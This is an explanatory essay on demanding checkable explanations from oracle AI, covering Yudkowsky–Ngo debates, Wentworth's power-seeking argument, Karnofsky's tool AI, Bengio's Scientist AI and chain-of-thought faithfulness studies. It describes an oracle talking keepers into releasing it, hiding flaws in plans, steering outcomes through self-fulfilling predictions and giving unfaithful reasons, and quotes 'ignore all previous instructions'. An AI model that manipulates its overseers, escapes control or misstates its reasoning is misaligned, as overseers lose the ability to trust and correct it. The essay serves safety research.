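# Demanding explanations from an oracle AI as a safeguard on its plans

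## Why an oracle's plan can be dangerous, and the demand for reasons

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that affects the world only through its answers to questions, so nothing further happens unless a person acts on an answer. Researchers who worry about machines much more intelligent than people have long discussed oracles as a way to use such a machine without letting it act directly on the world. The standing objection is that people do act on answers. An oracle can return a plan, a sequence of actions that people or machines may carry out, and a harmful plan causes harm no matter who carries it out. One proposed safeguard is to make the oracle justify its plans in terms that people can check before acting on them.

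*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes the basic case for the design. It contrasts oracles with "genies", AIs that try to bring about what their owners wish for, and "sovereigns", which act on goals of their own. An oracle has no manipulators and communicates only by text, so it cannot build itself a factory. A safe oracle is also easier to define, because the definition avoids much of the long description that human values would require. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want different values in an AI that acts in the world, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

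None of this makes the answers safe, according to the same paper. An oracle might talk its keepers into releasing it, give them a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares switch it off. In role-playing experiments, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and persuaded three of five gatekeepers to let him out. Limiting the answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow down this kind of manipulation, but it would also make the oracle much less useful for producing plans.

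Suppose a river basin authority asks an oracle how to end water shortages in the basin within ten years. The oracle returns a plan of 40 steps. Some change the price of water, some build storage, and one hands the daily decisions about dam releases to a control program. The authority asked because nobody there could have worked out such a plan unaided. The checker is whoever must now decide whether to act on the plan, together with any models and consultants they can bring in.

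### Selecting plans by where they lead

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued about planning systems in a series of written conversations that Nate Soares moderated. They began with a broader question, whether an AI could be very good at understanding the world without being much of an agent. Ngo thought it could, because a system that had only learned to answer questions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky was thinking of very hard tasks, above all a pivotal act (an action strong enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world), and doubted that an AI could do them without also having the dangerous abilities.

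On 8 September Ngo proposed a test case, a system that makes much better plans than any human but, instead of carrying them out, "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system uses to select the plans people look at, and why it should matter that its output passes through humans on the way to the laboratory or the internet. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he saw no obvious difference between it sending the DNA sequences straight to a synthesis lab and a person reading them and retyping them into an email. He presumed that Ngo did not think the retyping made anyone safer, so he asked where the difference in safety came from.

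A planner, however it works inside, has to choose a few sequences of actions from an enormous number of possible ones, and it chooses them by where they lead. In the river basin, it might score each candidate by the expected water shortfall in year ten. Fish, farm jobs and who controls the dams affect that score only if somebody included them. A plan that empties the valley of farmers could therefore score very well, and the planner could return it without ill will or any other motive.

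Ngo asked why a planning system could not treat its plans the way the visual cortex treats objects, which it recognises without pursuing any goal. He expected the answer that people would train the planner by giving feedback on its plans, so it would learn to make plans that get good feedback, which may not be good plans. Yudkowsky agreed that selecting for approval is still selecting for an outcome, namely that people press "approve". Even if training avoids this and delivers exactly what the trainers asked for, the system still produces plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. Without this property, it would not be a planner. Yudkowsky had earlier compared a dangerous AI with a broken time machine, a mindless device that outputs whichever actions will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world,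 and a strong enough search can find it however the search works.

Ngo described a planner that takes a situation and a goal as input, and supposed that people give it a situation that nobody is actually in. Its plan would reach the goal if someone in that situation followed it, but the planner is not trying to achieve anything in its own situation. Yudkowsky conceded that this was a coherent thing to build and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but he had reservations. Training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical problems, just as natural selection for reproductive fitness did not produce animals that explicitly aim at fitness. Outputs that would kill or corrupt the operators in an imagined situation might do the same to the real operators. And anyone who gives the planner the real world as its "hypothetical" gets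 the dangerous version without changing the planner. The river authority does this because it needs a plan for its real basin.

Soares raised an objection he expected from readers, that describing a workable plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that only one line of outer code would turn a machine that describes plans into one that executes them. The basin plan shows how small the difference can be, because one of its steps puts a program in charge of the dams. An authority that follows the plan exactly gives software the power to act.

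Ngo also wondered whether it would help to let through only the broad outline of a plan, leaving less room for anything that works against the people who carry it out. Yudkowsky answered that he could write a one-line program that tells Ngo to go and save the world, and that it would be very safe, but such a program would also be useless. In his view, the danger comes from how much work the system must do to find the plan, and a short plan that solves a hard problem still takes that work to find.

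This is a strong argument against the belief that plans are safe if they come from a machine that cannot act on the world itself, but a weaker one about how often plans turn out harmful. Ngo repeatedly discussed systems only somewhat beyond human ability, and hoped that such a system might spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and one per cent on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of nanosystems that spends one per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. But he readily agreed that existing systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without the general search abilities even to try to take over the world.

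### How many of the working plans are harmful

Raemon, in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, gives an answer from another researcher, John Wentworth. The post paraphrases a real conversation, with some fiction added. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to human values, because those values are complicated. A plan has to meet many separate conditions to respect them, and a ranking based only on effectiveness doesn't account for those conditions.

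This argument is about a list of plans and doesn't depend on there being an agent. Even if an oracle is honest and easy to interpret, the plan it reads off the list will probably involve someone or something gaining power in a way that people would hate. Wentworth attributes this problem to the difficulty of the search itself, not to the AI that decides or acts. In the river basin example, such plans would secure the water by taking control of the dams, the budget and the farms upstream.

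Someone, evidently Ngo, replied below the post that the argument proves too much. The same steps apply if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs win without seizing anything. Ngo rejected the argument for chess, thought it very likely failed for a poem of Shakespeare's standard, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis too, but was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. Founding a large company and curing cancer fall somewhere in between, and Wentworth's reasoning does not show where the danger starts. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. By that measure, ending a water shortage looks more dangerous than chess or mathematics, since the planner has to predict farmers and voters as well as rainfall, and power over other people's water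 would obviously help. It is still a far more modest task than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Reading the plan before acting on it

Raemon raises two objections to an imagined researcher, thoughtful but a bit too optimistic, who will "just inspect the plans" and refuse any that look unfriendly. The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and reading each one with great care means getting through a lot of them before reaching a good one. Wentworth adds that people tend to picture an oracle that generates 100 plans, perhaps half of them reasonable, when the space of possible plans is so vast that hardly any of them are worth having.

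An example with invented numbers shows why the two answers are worse together than apart. Suppose an oracle produces 10,000 plans, and a checker recognises every good plan and catches 99 of every 100 harmful ones. If half of the plans are good, the checker passes 5,000 good plans and 50 harmful ones, so about 99% of the plans that pass are good. If only one plan is good, the checker passes that one and about 100 harmful ones, so about 99% of the plans that pass are harmful. The value of an inspection therefore depends as much on the oracle's usual output, which is in dispute, as on the checker's skill. Training the oracle to return only plans that seem reasonable may not help, since it might, as Raemon points out, produce harmful plans that seem reasonable.

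The checker could test the oracle instead of the plan. One method in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is to ask only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then pick perhaps a thousand of the answers at random and test them exhaustively. People must pick the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot work out which answers they will test. This gives a decent estimate of how trustworthy the oracle is on questions of that kind. The method is poorly suited to the river basin, because the authority cannot solve its problem unaided and will learn whether the plan worked only at the end of the ten years.

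### An oracle with no stake in the result

The arguments so far assume that the oracle seeks outcomes, but some researchers hope to build one that doesn't. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that acting on the system's advice in any way makes it an agent.

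Matt MacDermott, a co-author who posts as mattmacdermott and was giving his own view, thought this went much too far. A powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause a certain outcome even if people try to prevent it, so its outputs have to change with how people will respond. An oracle that works as intended chooses its answers by a criterion such as truth, which does not depend on what the reader does next. If readers respond differently, the outcome changes, and the oracle does not compensate. (MacDermott set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, where the answer helps to make itself true.) Suppose the river authority intends to remove the step about the control program. An agent bent on controlling the dams would foresee this and get the same effect through another step, while a truthful oracle would give the same answer as before.

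*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a requirement on training. The data, the type of model and the prior (the probabilities from which the system starts) must determine the answers, and no part of training may reward or select a version of the system for the effects of its answers. The reasoning is that a search can reliably find a rare and complicated harm only with a signal of how close it is getting, and training under this rule supplies none.

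If the requirement holds, it removes much of what people fear from oracles, including plans that the machine has shaped to win approval. It does not answer Yudkowsky's question about the criterion for choosing a plan. The sentence "this plan would end the shortages within ten years" may be true of many plans, so being truthful is not enough to pick one. The person asking determines the choice by naming a goal. If they ask "which plan is most likely to end the shortages?", the perfectly truthful answer is the item at the top of Wentworth's list.

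MacDermott accepted part of this. He wrote that people can extract more agency from an oracle by asking it for plans or by wiring it into a feedback loop with its surroundings, though asking for plans worried him much less. Another participant gave the example of people who ask the oracle what code to put into their robot and then install it. The answers would probably be harmless if a random process connected them to the world, but nobody wants an oracle for that. Raymond D, who thought that the 2025 paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and non-agents, argued in the same discussion that an agent can arise by accident wherever a consistent path leads from the oracle's outputs to the world. He added that several models of the world may fit the data equally well, each with its own consistent set of answers, so the system has some freedom that no comparison with the data can detect.

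Bengio and colleagues say their argument does not cover people who deliberately put an honest system to harmful use, honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents that someone builds around the system. None of these exclusions clearly describes a well-meaning authority that carries out a correct plan with terrible side effects. Their design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer when its predicted harm is too high, which helps somewhat if the guardrail's questions cover those side effects.

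### Asking for reasons as well as a plan

A checker who only reads the plan must judge its 40 instructions unaided. Demanding explanations is a stronger form of inspection. The oracle must give a checkable explanation with each recommendation, meaning reasons whose steps the checker can test without trusting the oracle, and the checker rejects any plan that comes without one. Suppose that step 12 of the basin plan raises the price of irrigation water in dry years. The explanation might include a figure for how much farms cut their use when the price rises, with a reference to meter readings from which anyone can recompute it. This partly answers Raemon's first question, about whether the checker can tell good plans from bad. But the checker may have to settle for weaker plans if the most effective ones are hard to explain.

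In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward an early version of this idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critical review of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. He accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

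Karnofsky illustrated the difference between an agent and a tool with two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes the action. The tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also score well. He distinguished his tool, which had no wishes, from the "oracle" of the time, which he understood as either a hostile mind locked in a box or a mind carefully designed to want to be helpful. His tool still counts as an oracle because it affects the world only through what it displays.

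The calculation is identical in both programs, and so is the resulting action, so anything that makes the tool safer has to come from the summary and from what people do after reading it. Karnofsky listed the right sort of contents for that summary. If the summary of the basin plan predicts that a third of the farms will close by year four, the authority can stop there or look at the runner-up. But the comparison with Google Maps makes the tool look safer than it is, because drivers know what roads are and a silly route wastes only half an hour. The calculation behind a 40-step plan may be more than anyone could follow, so a readable summary has to leave out nearly all of it, and the machine produces the summary too. Karnofsky expected no trickery at that stage, because nothing in the program would benefit from it. That is reasonable for the program he described, but not for a system trained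 on whether users accept its explanations. Ngo's point about feedback then applies to the explanations as well, and training can favour persuasive explanations over correct ones.

A request to explain a plan can also mean several things. The checker may want to know which data and reasoning steps led the system to choose this plan over the others available. An explanation that reports these correctly is called faithful, and it is a statement about the machine. It would matter to the river authority if the oracle gave flood safety as its reason for the control program when its scoring actually favoured any plan with fewer human decisions.

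An explanation of why the plan should work is separate from an account of how the oracle reached it. The explanation concerns water, prices and concrete, and it can be correct even if the oracle reached the plan by a different route, just as a mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it afterwards. Hydrologists and economists can test the explanation without looking inside the oracle, but they can also find it convincing when it is wrong.

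The plan will also have side effects. The shortages may end exactly as predicted while a downstream fishery collapses for lack of spring floods, or while the last engineers who could run the dams without the program retire. Yudkowsky's question and Wentworth's list concern harms of this kind, where the plan reaches its goal by means that nobody would have chosen. A complete and correct account of why the shortages will end need not mention the fishery, because the loss of the fish plays no part in ending them.

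## Getting the oracle to state its reasons: Bengio's Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is a design for an oracle that reaches at least some of its answers through sentences people can read. Bengio's 2025 paper describes two parts, a world model that produces theories to explain observations and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Explanations would start as a summary. A person or another AI could then ask why any argument in it holds and question the reply in turn, much as scientists do when reviewing each other's work.

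The theories would consist of statements that are either true or false, so the probability of a chain of arguments can be calculated. It is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken assuming the earlier steps are true. Five steps at 0.9 each come to about 0.59. A language model's word probabilities don't allow this calculation because they measure how likely a particular wording is, and people can word a true claim in so many ways that any one wording is improbable.

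In 2026 Bengio and colleagues replaced this outline with definitions and requirements. Their Predictor assigns a probability to a statement. An Explainer proposes further statements relevant to the question, and a scaffold of ordinary, inspectable code calls the Predictor and controls how its answers are used. Suppose the river authority asks this system whether the basin plan would end the shortages within ten years. The process of answering starts with the text the Predictor was trained on.

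### Marking who said what

A language model learns which words tend to come next in a large and fairly indiscriminate body of text, so it learns what people write, whether or not it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, describes a different way of preparing the training data. This method, called contextualization, puts every record into one of two forms. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results appear as plain facts. Everything else appears as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

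The data therefore include a gauge reading from the lower dam as a fact about the river. When a consultant writes in a 2024 report that "farmers will grow less thirsty crops if water costs more", the data record only that she wrote this, which is true even if she is wrong about farmers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The data record that the society said so, but the Predictor can still give the claim itself almost no probability because it fits so badly with everything else. The data also record remarks that cannot be true or false, such as "Hello!", as things that somebody said.

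This keeps the system from treating a claim as true just because it is often repeated. It also removes a reason to imitate the writers, whose goals and deceptions the system tries to explain instead. LawZero points out that even "ignore all previous instructions", a phrase people use to hijack language models, becomes only a record that someone wrote those words. If the authority later gives the system a new consultants' report, the system has to sort that report's claims in the same way.

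Correct sorting matters because the Predictor takes whatever is in factual form as true. A badly calibrated gauge could therefore mislead it more than a lying consultant. The line between factual statements and claims is also unclear. LawZero counts "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as claims, though they let the designers give some scientific statements factual status. Few people will dispute the smoking example, but the basin plan depends on statements like "higher prices reduce water use", which the authority needs to be able to question. Bengio and colleagues expect sorting errors to be rare, and recommend data checks and more caution where safety is at stake.

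### The statement behind the claim

The consultant's record shows only that she made a claim about farmers, but the authority wants to know whether farmers will in fact switch crops. Nobody has observed this, so "farmers switch crops" is a latent statement, a true-or-false sentence whose probability the system has to infer. When a question involves a record that someone claimed X, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include X itself among the statements that might account for the record.

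Some invented numbers show how a claim can count as evidence without counting as a fact. Suppose that the Predictor begins with a probability of 0.5 that farmers in the basin will switch crops when water prices rise. An independent agronomist then publishes the claim that they will. If someone like her would publish it with probability 0.7 when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, Bayes' rule gives

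(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

A seed company then makes the same claim. Because it sells the new seed, it would make this claim nine times out of ten whether or not farmers were going to switch. The posterior, which is the probability of the statement after taking the evidence into account, therefore stays at 0.7. A system that counted how often the claim appears would have become more confident both times.

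Without the rule, the Predictor would get very little training in this. Most writing outside mathematics and the formal sciences consists of claims, so a system trained only on the records would mainly learn to predict who says what. The rule forces it to give "farmers switch crops" a probability and to use that probability to explain the agronomist's article, the consultant's report and a report that disagrees. If it explains them badly, training corrects the probability.

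The authors expect these statements to keep their ordinary meaning, because one fact about farmers can explain many records. Planting surveys, seed sales and articles in several languages all become easier to predict if farmers really do switch. Statements about the world also constrain each other in a way that records of speech do not. It can be true that one expert said farmers switch and another said they don't, but only one of the experts can be right.

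This expectation is reasonable, but Bengio and colleagues present it as an assumption that needs testing. The sentence "farmers switch crops" might come to mean something more like "experts would agree that farmers switch crops". In most of the data, both statements are true or both are false, so there would be little sign of which meaning the sentence had taken on. They are most likely to differ for a plan that no expert has seen before, which is the kind the authority is asking about. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing with matched pairs of questions, one about the fact and one about the claim, and with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

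### From statements to an answer

The Predictor takes a context and a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true in that context. The target is always the posterior probability, which depends on the fixed set of records and on a prior that favours simpler causal models of the world. The Predictor can still be wrong if the records are sparse, the prior is poor or there is too little computing power.

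Scientist AI can answer a question in a single pass through its network, or more slowly by using the Explainer, which is also a trained model. The Explainer samples a small set of statements relevant to the question, sometimes with a structure such as a chain of causes. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and how likely the answer is in each case. Too many statements could matter for the system to consider them all, so it can draw several small sets, work out an answer from each and average the answers.

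Take the simplest case, where the Explainer proposes only "farmers switch crops". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.7. It also estimates that the plan succeeds with probability 0.8 if farmers switch and 0.2 if they do not. The answer must then be

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

Out of 1,000 imagined futures, farmers switch in 700, and the plan works in 560 of those. It works in only 60 of the other 300, so its overall probability of success is 0.62. The system can return the statement together with the 0.62 as an explanation. Bengio and colleagues compare this explanation to a proof sketch, because a mathematician with a good sketch can be more confident in a conjecture than one with only the conjecture.

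The river authority can then ask its own agronomists whether 0.7 is reasonable, and it can see that the plan fails four times out of five if farmers keep their present crops. It can also ask the system about "farmers switch crops" as a new question, and may learn that the answer depends on whether anyone will buy the new crops. But the questioning has to stop somewhere, sometimes at a measurement or a proof, but often at a number the network produced without giving any further reason.

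Long plans will also tend to score lower than their readers hope. If each of the 40 steps in the basin plan has a 0.98 chance of working, given that the earlier ones worked, the chance that all 40 work is about 0.45.

When the Predictor does give a very high or very low number, the checker needs to know whether to believe it. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of caution as an answer near certainty that the posterior does not support. With their tolerance set to 0.1, for example, an answer above 0.95 would be a failure if the posterior were below 0.9. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training goes on, assuming that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior for the kind of questions people actually ask it. Most of the difficulty is in that assumption, and only experiments can show whether a real training run meets it. Even then, rare questions could still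 get overconfident answers.

### Why training may not reward the effects of answers

Accuracy alone does not determine what the Predictor should answer, because giving some answers helps make them true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose.

Bengio and colleagues give a more mathematical example. A number moves up or down by one at each step. If the system announces a probability between a quarter and three quarters that the number will move up, that becomes the actual probability, so any announcement in that range is accurate. A system could steer the number towards ten, and keep a perfect forecasting record, by announcing three quarters whenever the number is below ten and a quarter whenever it is above. The basin plan is somewhat similar,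 since farmers are more likely to join a scheme that they expect to succeed.

This is why the rule forbids training that rewards or selects the system for the effects of its answers. If authorities that used one saved version had fewer shortages afterwards, the developers may not choose it for that reason. They also may not train on whether readers liked an explanation. This answers much of the earlier worry that training on user feedback would favour persuasive explanations over correct ones, although people can still find an explanation persuasive when the system wasn't trained to persuade.

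The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of publishing its own answers. Developers may also record what happened afterwards, as ordinary observations for a later training run. If an answer will affect the outcome, the scaffold looks for a probability that stays correct once published. Suppose the plan's chance of success were 0.3 plus half of the published probability. The scaffold would publish 0.6, the only number that works, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. In other cases several numbers may qualify, and then the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people have audited.

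The rule also has a formal version, which requires training to run in the same way if someone swapped futures that the prior treats as equally likely. In the moving-number example, a Predictor with this symmetry must pull towards minus ten as strongly as towards ten, so it cannot steer to ten from both sides. It could still steer to zero, which is its own mirror image. The authors acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they do not analyse. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every Predictor it produces, since a half-trained network will make lopsided errors.

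The paper uses this rule in its main theorem to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers would raise the probability of some specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail withholding the riskiest answers. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

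The algebra is short, but nobody can compute *R* or *C* in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is modest because no reward steers training towards those errors. They give the example of a harm that needs 10,000 separate errors, each present in 1 in 100 Predictors. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors with all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. Errors in a real network can share a cause, so this figure is a poor guide to actual systems, and Bengio and colleagues do not rely on it. Experiments could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove it.

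### When the reasons do not fit the answer

A system with no incentive to please its readers could still give reasons that have little to do with its answers. Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on the laws of probability to prevent this. Suppose the authority also asks for a direct answer, without the Explainer, and gets 0.9. This contradicts the 0.62 from the statement about crops. Raising the 0.7 probability that farmers switch cannot remove the contradiction, because the plan would succeed with probability only 0.8 even if they were certain to switch. The direct answer or at least one of the two conditional probabilities must therefore be wrong, and the checker can discover this with simple arithmetic.

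Bengio and his co-authors claim that a rationale which looks plausible but does not support its conclusion must break the laws of probability, and that training penalises this. The training objective measures how far the Predictor is from the posterior, and it reaches zero only when the two agree on every question. Because the posterior obeys the laws of probability, a Predictor whose probabilities conflict must differ from it somewhere, so its objective must be above zero. The latent statements also feed into the final answer, and training corrects the network through them, so the stated reasoning has to help with prediction. A falsely reassuring answer would need a wrong probability at one of the stated steps, where somebody might notice it.

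This is a good reason to expect some pressure against empty rationales, but it does not show how strong the pressure is. Any network trained in practice will have an objective above zero, and the authors expect that the Predictor will never be perfectly consistent. They specify only where the objective's minimum lies, so one suitable objective might penalise the gap between 0.9 and 0.62 by its square, about 0.078, and another might penalise it a thousand times less. The pressure also depends on how often training compares a plan's direct score with the statements behind it. Perfectly consistent numbers can all be wrong, so an explanation can pass this test and still convince the checker of something false.

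A more basic difficulty remains even when all the numbers are consistent. Suppose that the Explainer had proposed a different latent statement, "the regional government keeps paying for new irrigation equipment". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.5, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.9 if the payments continue and 0.34 if they stop. The answer is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.45 + 0.17 = 0.62.

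Both explanations are consistent with the same answer, but they call for different actions. The authority should send advisers to the farms if crops matter most, and get a commitment from the government before it builds anything if the payments matter most. It cannot tell from this consistency which explanation the network relied on, or whether it relied on either. The network might have reached 0.62 because the plan resembles others that did moderately well, and then produced numbers about crops that fit that answer.

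No choice of objective would remove this problem, because a consistent set of probabilities satisfies the same equation for every statement. Even a coin toss in another country satisfies it, since heads has a probability of 0.5 and the plan succeeds with probability 0.62 whether or not the coin lands heads. A checker can discard the coin toss because it doesn't affect the plan's chances, whereas switching crops changes them by 0.6 and the government payments change them by 0.56. Many relevant statements will still be left after this check.

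The checker can test more by asking about both statements together. Success with the payments accounts for 0.45 of all cases, and success without crop switching accounts for only 0.06. So in at least 0.39 of all cases the payments continue and farmers switch. If the two were independent, this would happen in only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of cases. Both explanations can therefore be right only if farmers are more likely to switch when the government pays, with a probability of at least 0.78 if the payments continue and at most 0.62 if they stop. This is believable, and the authority can ask the Predictor and people who know the farmers whether it is true. This check would rule out a pair of explanations that implied something absurd, but passing it doesn't show which reason the network used.

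The slower route through the Explainer offers some assurance that the explanation is faithful. When the system computes its answer by averaging over "farmers switch crops", that statement enters the calculation, and anyone with access to the scaffold can change the 0.7 and watch the answer change. A justification that a system writes after it has decided offers no such assurance. But the assurance covers only the averaging, not the process inside the network that produced 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, or the one that made the Explainer choose crops over government payments. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting this latent knowledge. Finding out which reasons a network actually used requires experiments on the network itself, of the kind that researchers have begun to run on existing language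 models.

### Who looks for the plan

In all these examples, somebody has already written the plan. The Predictor receives a sentence such as "if the authority carries out this plan, the shortages will end within ten years" and returns a number. It does not search for a better plan. Even with only ten options for each of the 40 steps, there are 10^40 possible plans, so something has to choose which ones to score.

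The authority's own staff could write the candidate plans, and the oracle would be a very good reviewer of them. But a reviewer helps only a little if the staff cannot think of a plan that works. The alternative is a machine search, which in this design belongs in the scaffold. A short program could ask another model for a thousand plans, put each one to the Predictor and return the plan with the highest score. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to consult an untrusted agentic model in this way, and acknowledge that the whole system may then be an agent even though the Predictor is not. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a similar division of labour between a generator, which supplies creative ideas, and a neutral estimator, which checks them.

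Bengio's 2025 paper had already considered moving the search closer to the oracle. Developers could train a network to produce answers in proportion to their probabilities, so that it suggests likely answers instead of scoring other people's. The paper also warns that a user who puts the system in the kind of feedback loop MacDermott mentioned may unintentionally turn it into an agent.

Keeping the search in readable code helps the checker because the program can log every plan it considered, every score and the rule it used to choose. If the code keeps the highest-scoring plan, and the chosen plan scored 0.62 and the runner-up 0.58, then "it had the highest score" is a faithful explanation of the choice. But the log does not show why the other model suggested those thousand plans, and most of the thinking may have happened in that step.

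An explicit rule can still be a bad one. "Return the plan most likely to end the shortages" is easy to audit, but it selects the plan at the top of Wentworth's list, where he expected most plans to involve a harmful gain in power. It will also tend to select plans that the Predictor overrates. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes, but they leave the safety of agentic scaffolds outside the paper's scope and do not settle whether their guarantees hold when several Predictors interact. If an authority wants an oracle to find plans as well as judge them, their safety argument therefore does not cover the component that finds the plans.

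### What existed by late 2026

Much of the design is still a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization has to achieve and which answers the training objective must favour, but they do not supply a finished contextualization algorithm or choose a particular objective. They leave it to later experiments to show that the statements keep their intended meaning, and that a Predictor can match the abilities of a language model given the same data and computing power. Their theorems show what would follow if a system met the requirements.

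Some of the mathematical tools already exist on a smaller scale. Bengio's 2025 paper proposed to build on generative flow networks, models that learn to produce objects in proportion to a given score, and cited several published training objectives whose only optimum is the correct probabilities. It also planned a quicker, less ambitious guardrail, which developers would make by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses. The full Scientist AI would need to be trained from scratch to avoid inheriting a language model's habit of imitating people.

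LawZero has been working on this since June 2025. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, which said in November 2026 that researchers were still building the system. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio planned at the launch to demonstrate the method with open-source models first. A successful demonstration would help persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

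LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental study, alongside overview and position papers, and that study did not test an Explainer or a Predictor. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of existing language models at one sentence of a text, either by masking part of the activity or by adding random noise, and asked the models which sentence it was. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could tell, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers were interested in whether a model might notice that it is in training. The same page describes the Scientist AI's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable", but so far this is an aim.

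Work on the separate parts was also still at the research project stage. *LawZero*, a listing from the AI safety research training programme MATS, offered a project to test whether language models generalise better when their training text makes its sources explicit. This is close to the first step of the design and does not need a complete Scientist AI. A later MATS listing again invited trainees to work on contextualization and on estimating a model's uncertainty.

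As an intermediate experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on contextualized data with the new objective, then comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. Such a model would lack the protection of training from scratch. But before anyone builds a full-scale Predictor, the experiment could show whether the statements the model gives as reasons improve its predictions, and whether a penalty on inconsistency makes empty rationales less common.

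## Checking that the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can be sensible, and even correct, without describing what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced the model's internal activity as it worked out 36 + 59. They found ordinary addition running alongside something like a lookup table, which helped to "add something near 36 to something near 60". When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, but the model's training text presumably contains many descriptions of carrying and none of what happens inside the model, so it would probably have given this account however it had reached the answer.

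An explanation is usually called faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, a definition that *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) takes from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. Barez and colleagues make this easier to test by setting more specific conditions. The stated steps must affect the answer, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the result. The answer must depend on those steps and not on an unstated motive, and the explanation must include every important cause, though not every internal calculation. They would also like the reasoning to be sound, but they accept that a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

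Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer, but the trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on such traces built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that it does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes why this assumption can fail. The question can influence the answer directly as well as through the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports signs of this in nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) on seven sets of problems. The answer was often already fixed inside the model before the trace reached it, and the rest of the trace didn't help produce it.

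Suppose the river authority's oracle says it recommends the basin plan because farmers will switch to crops that need less water. It might instead have picked the plan because a similar one did well elsewhere, or because the plan came first in a list. The explanation would sound equally plausible in all three cases, so the authority has to run experiments to find the real reason.

### Planting a cue in the question

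One experiment adds a known influence to the question. A researcher asks an AI a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and asks again with a cue that points to a wrong option. If the answer changes to that option, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

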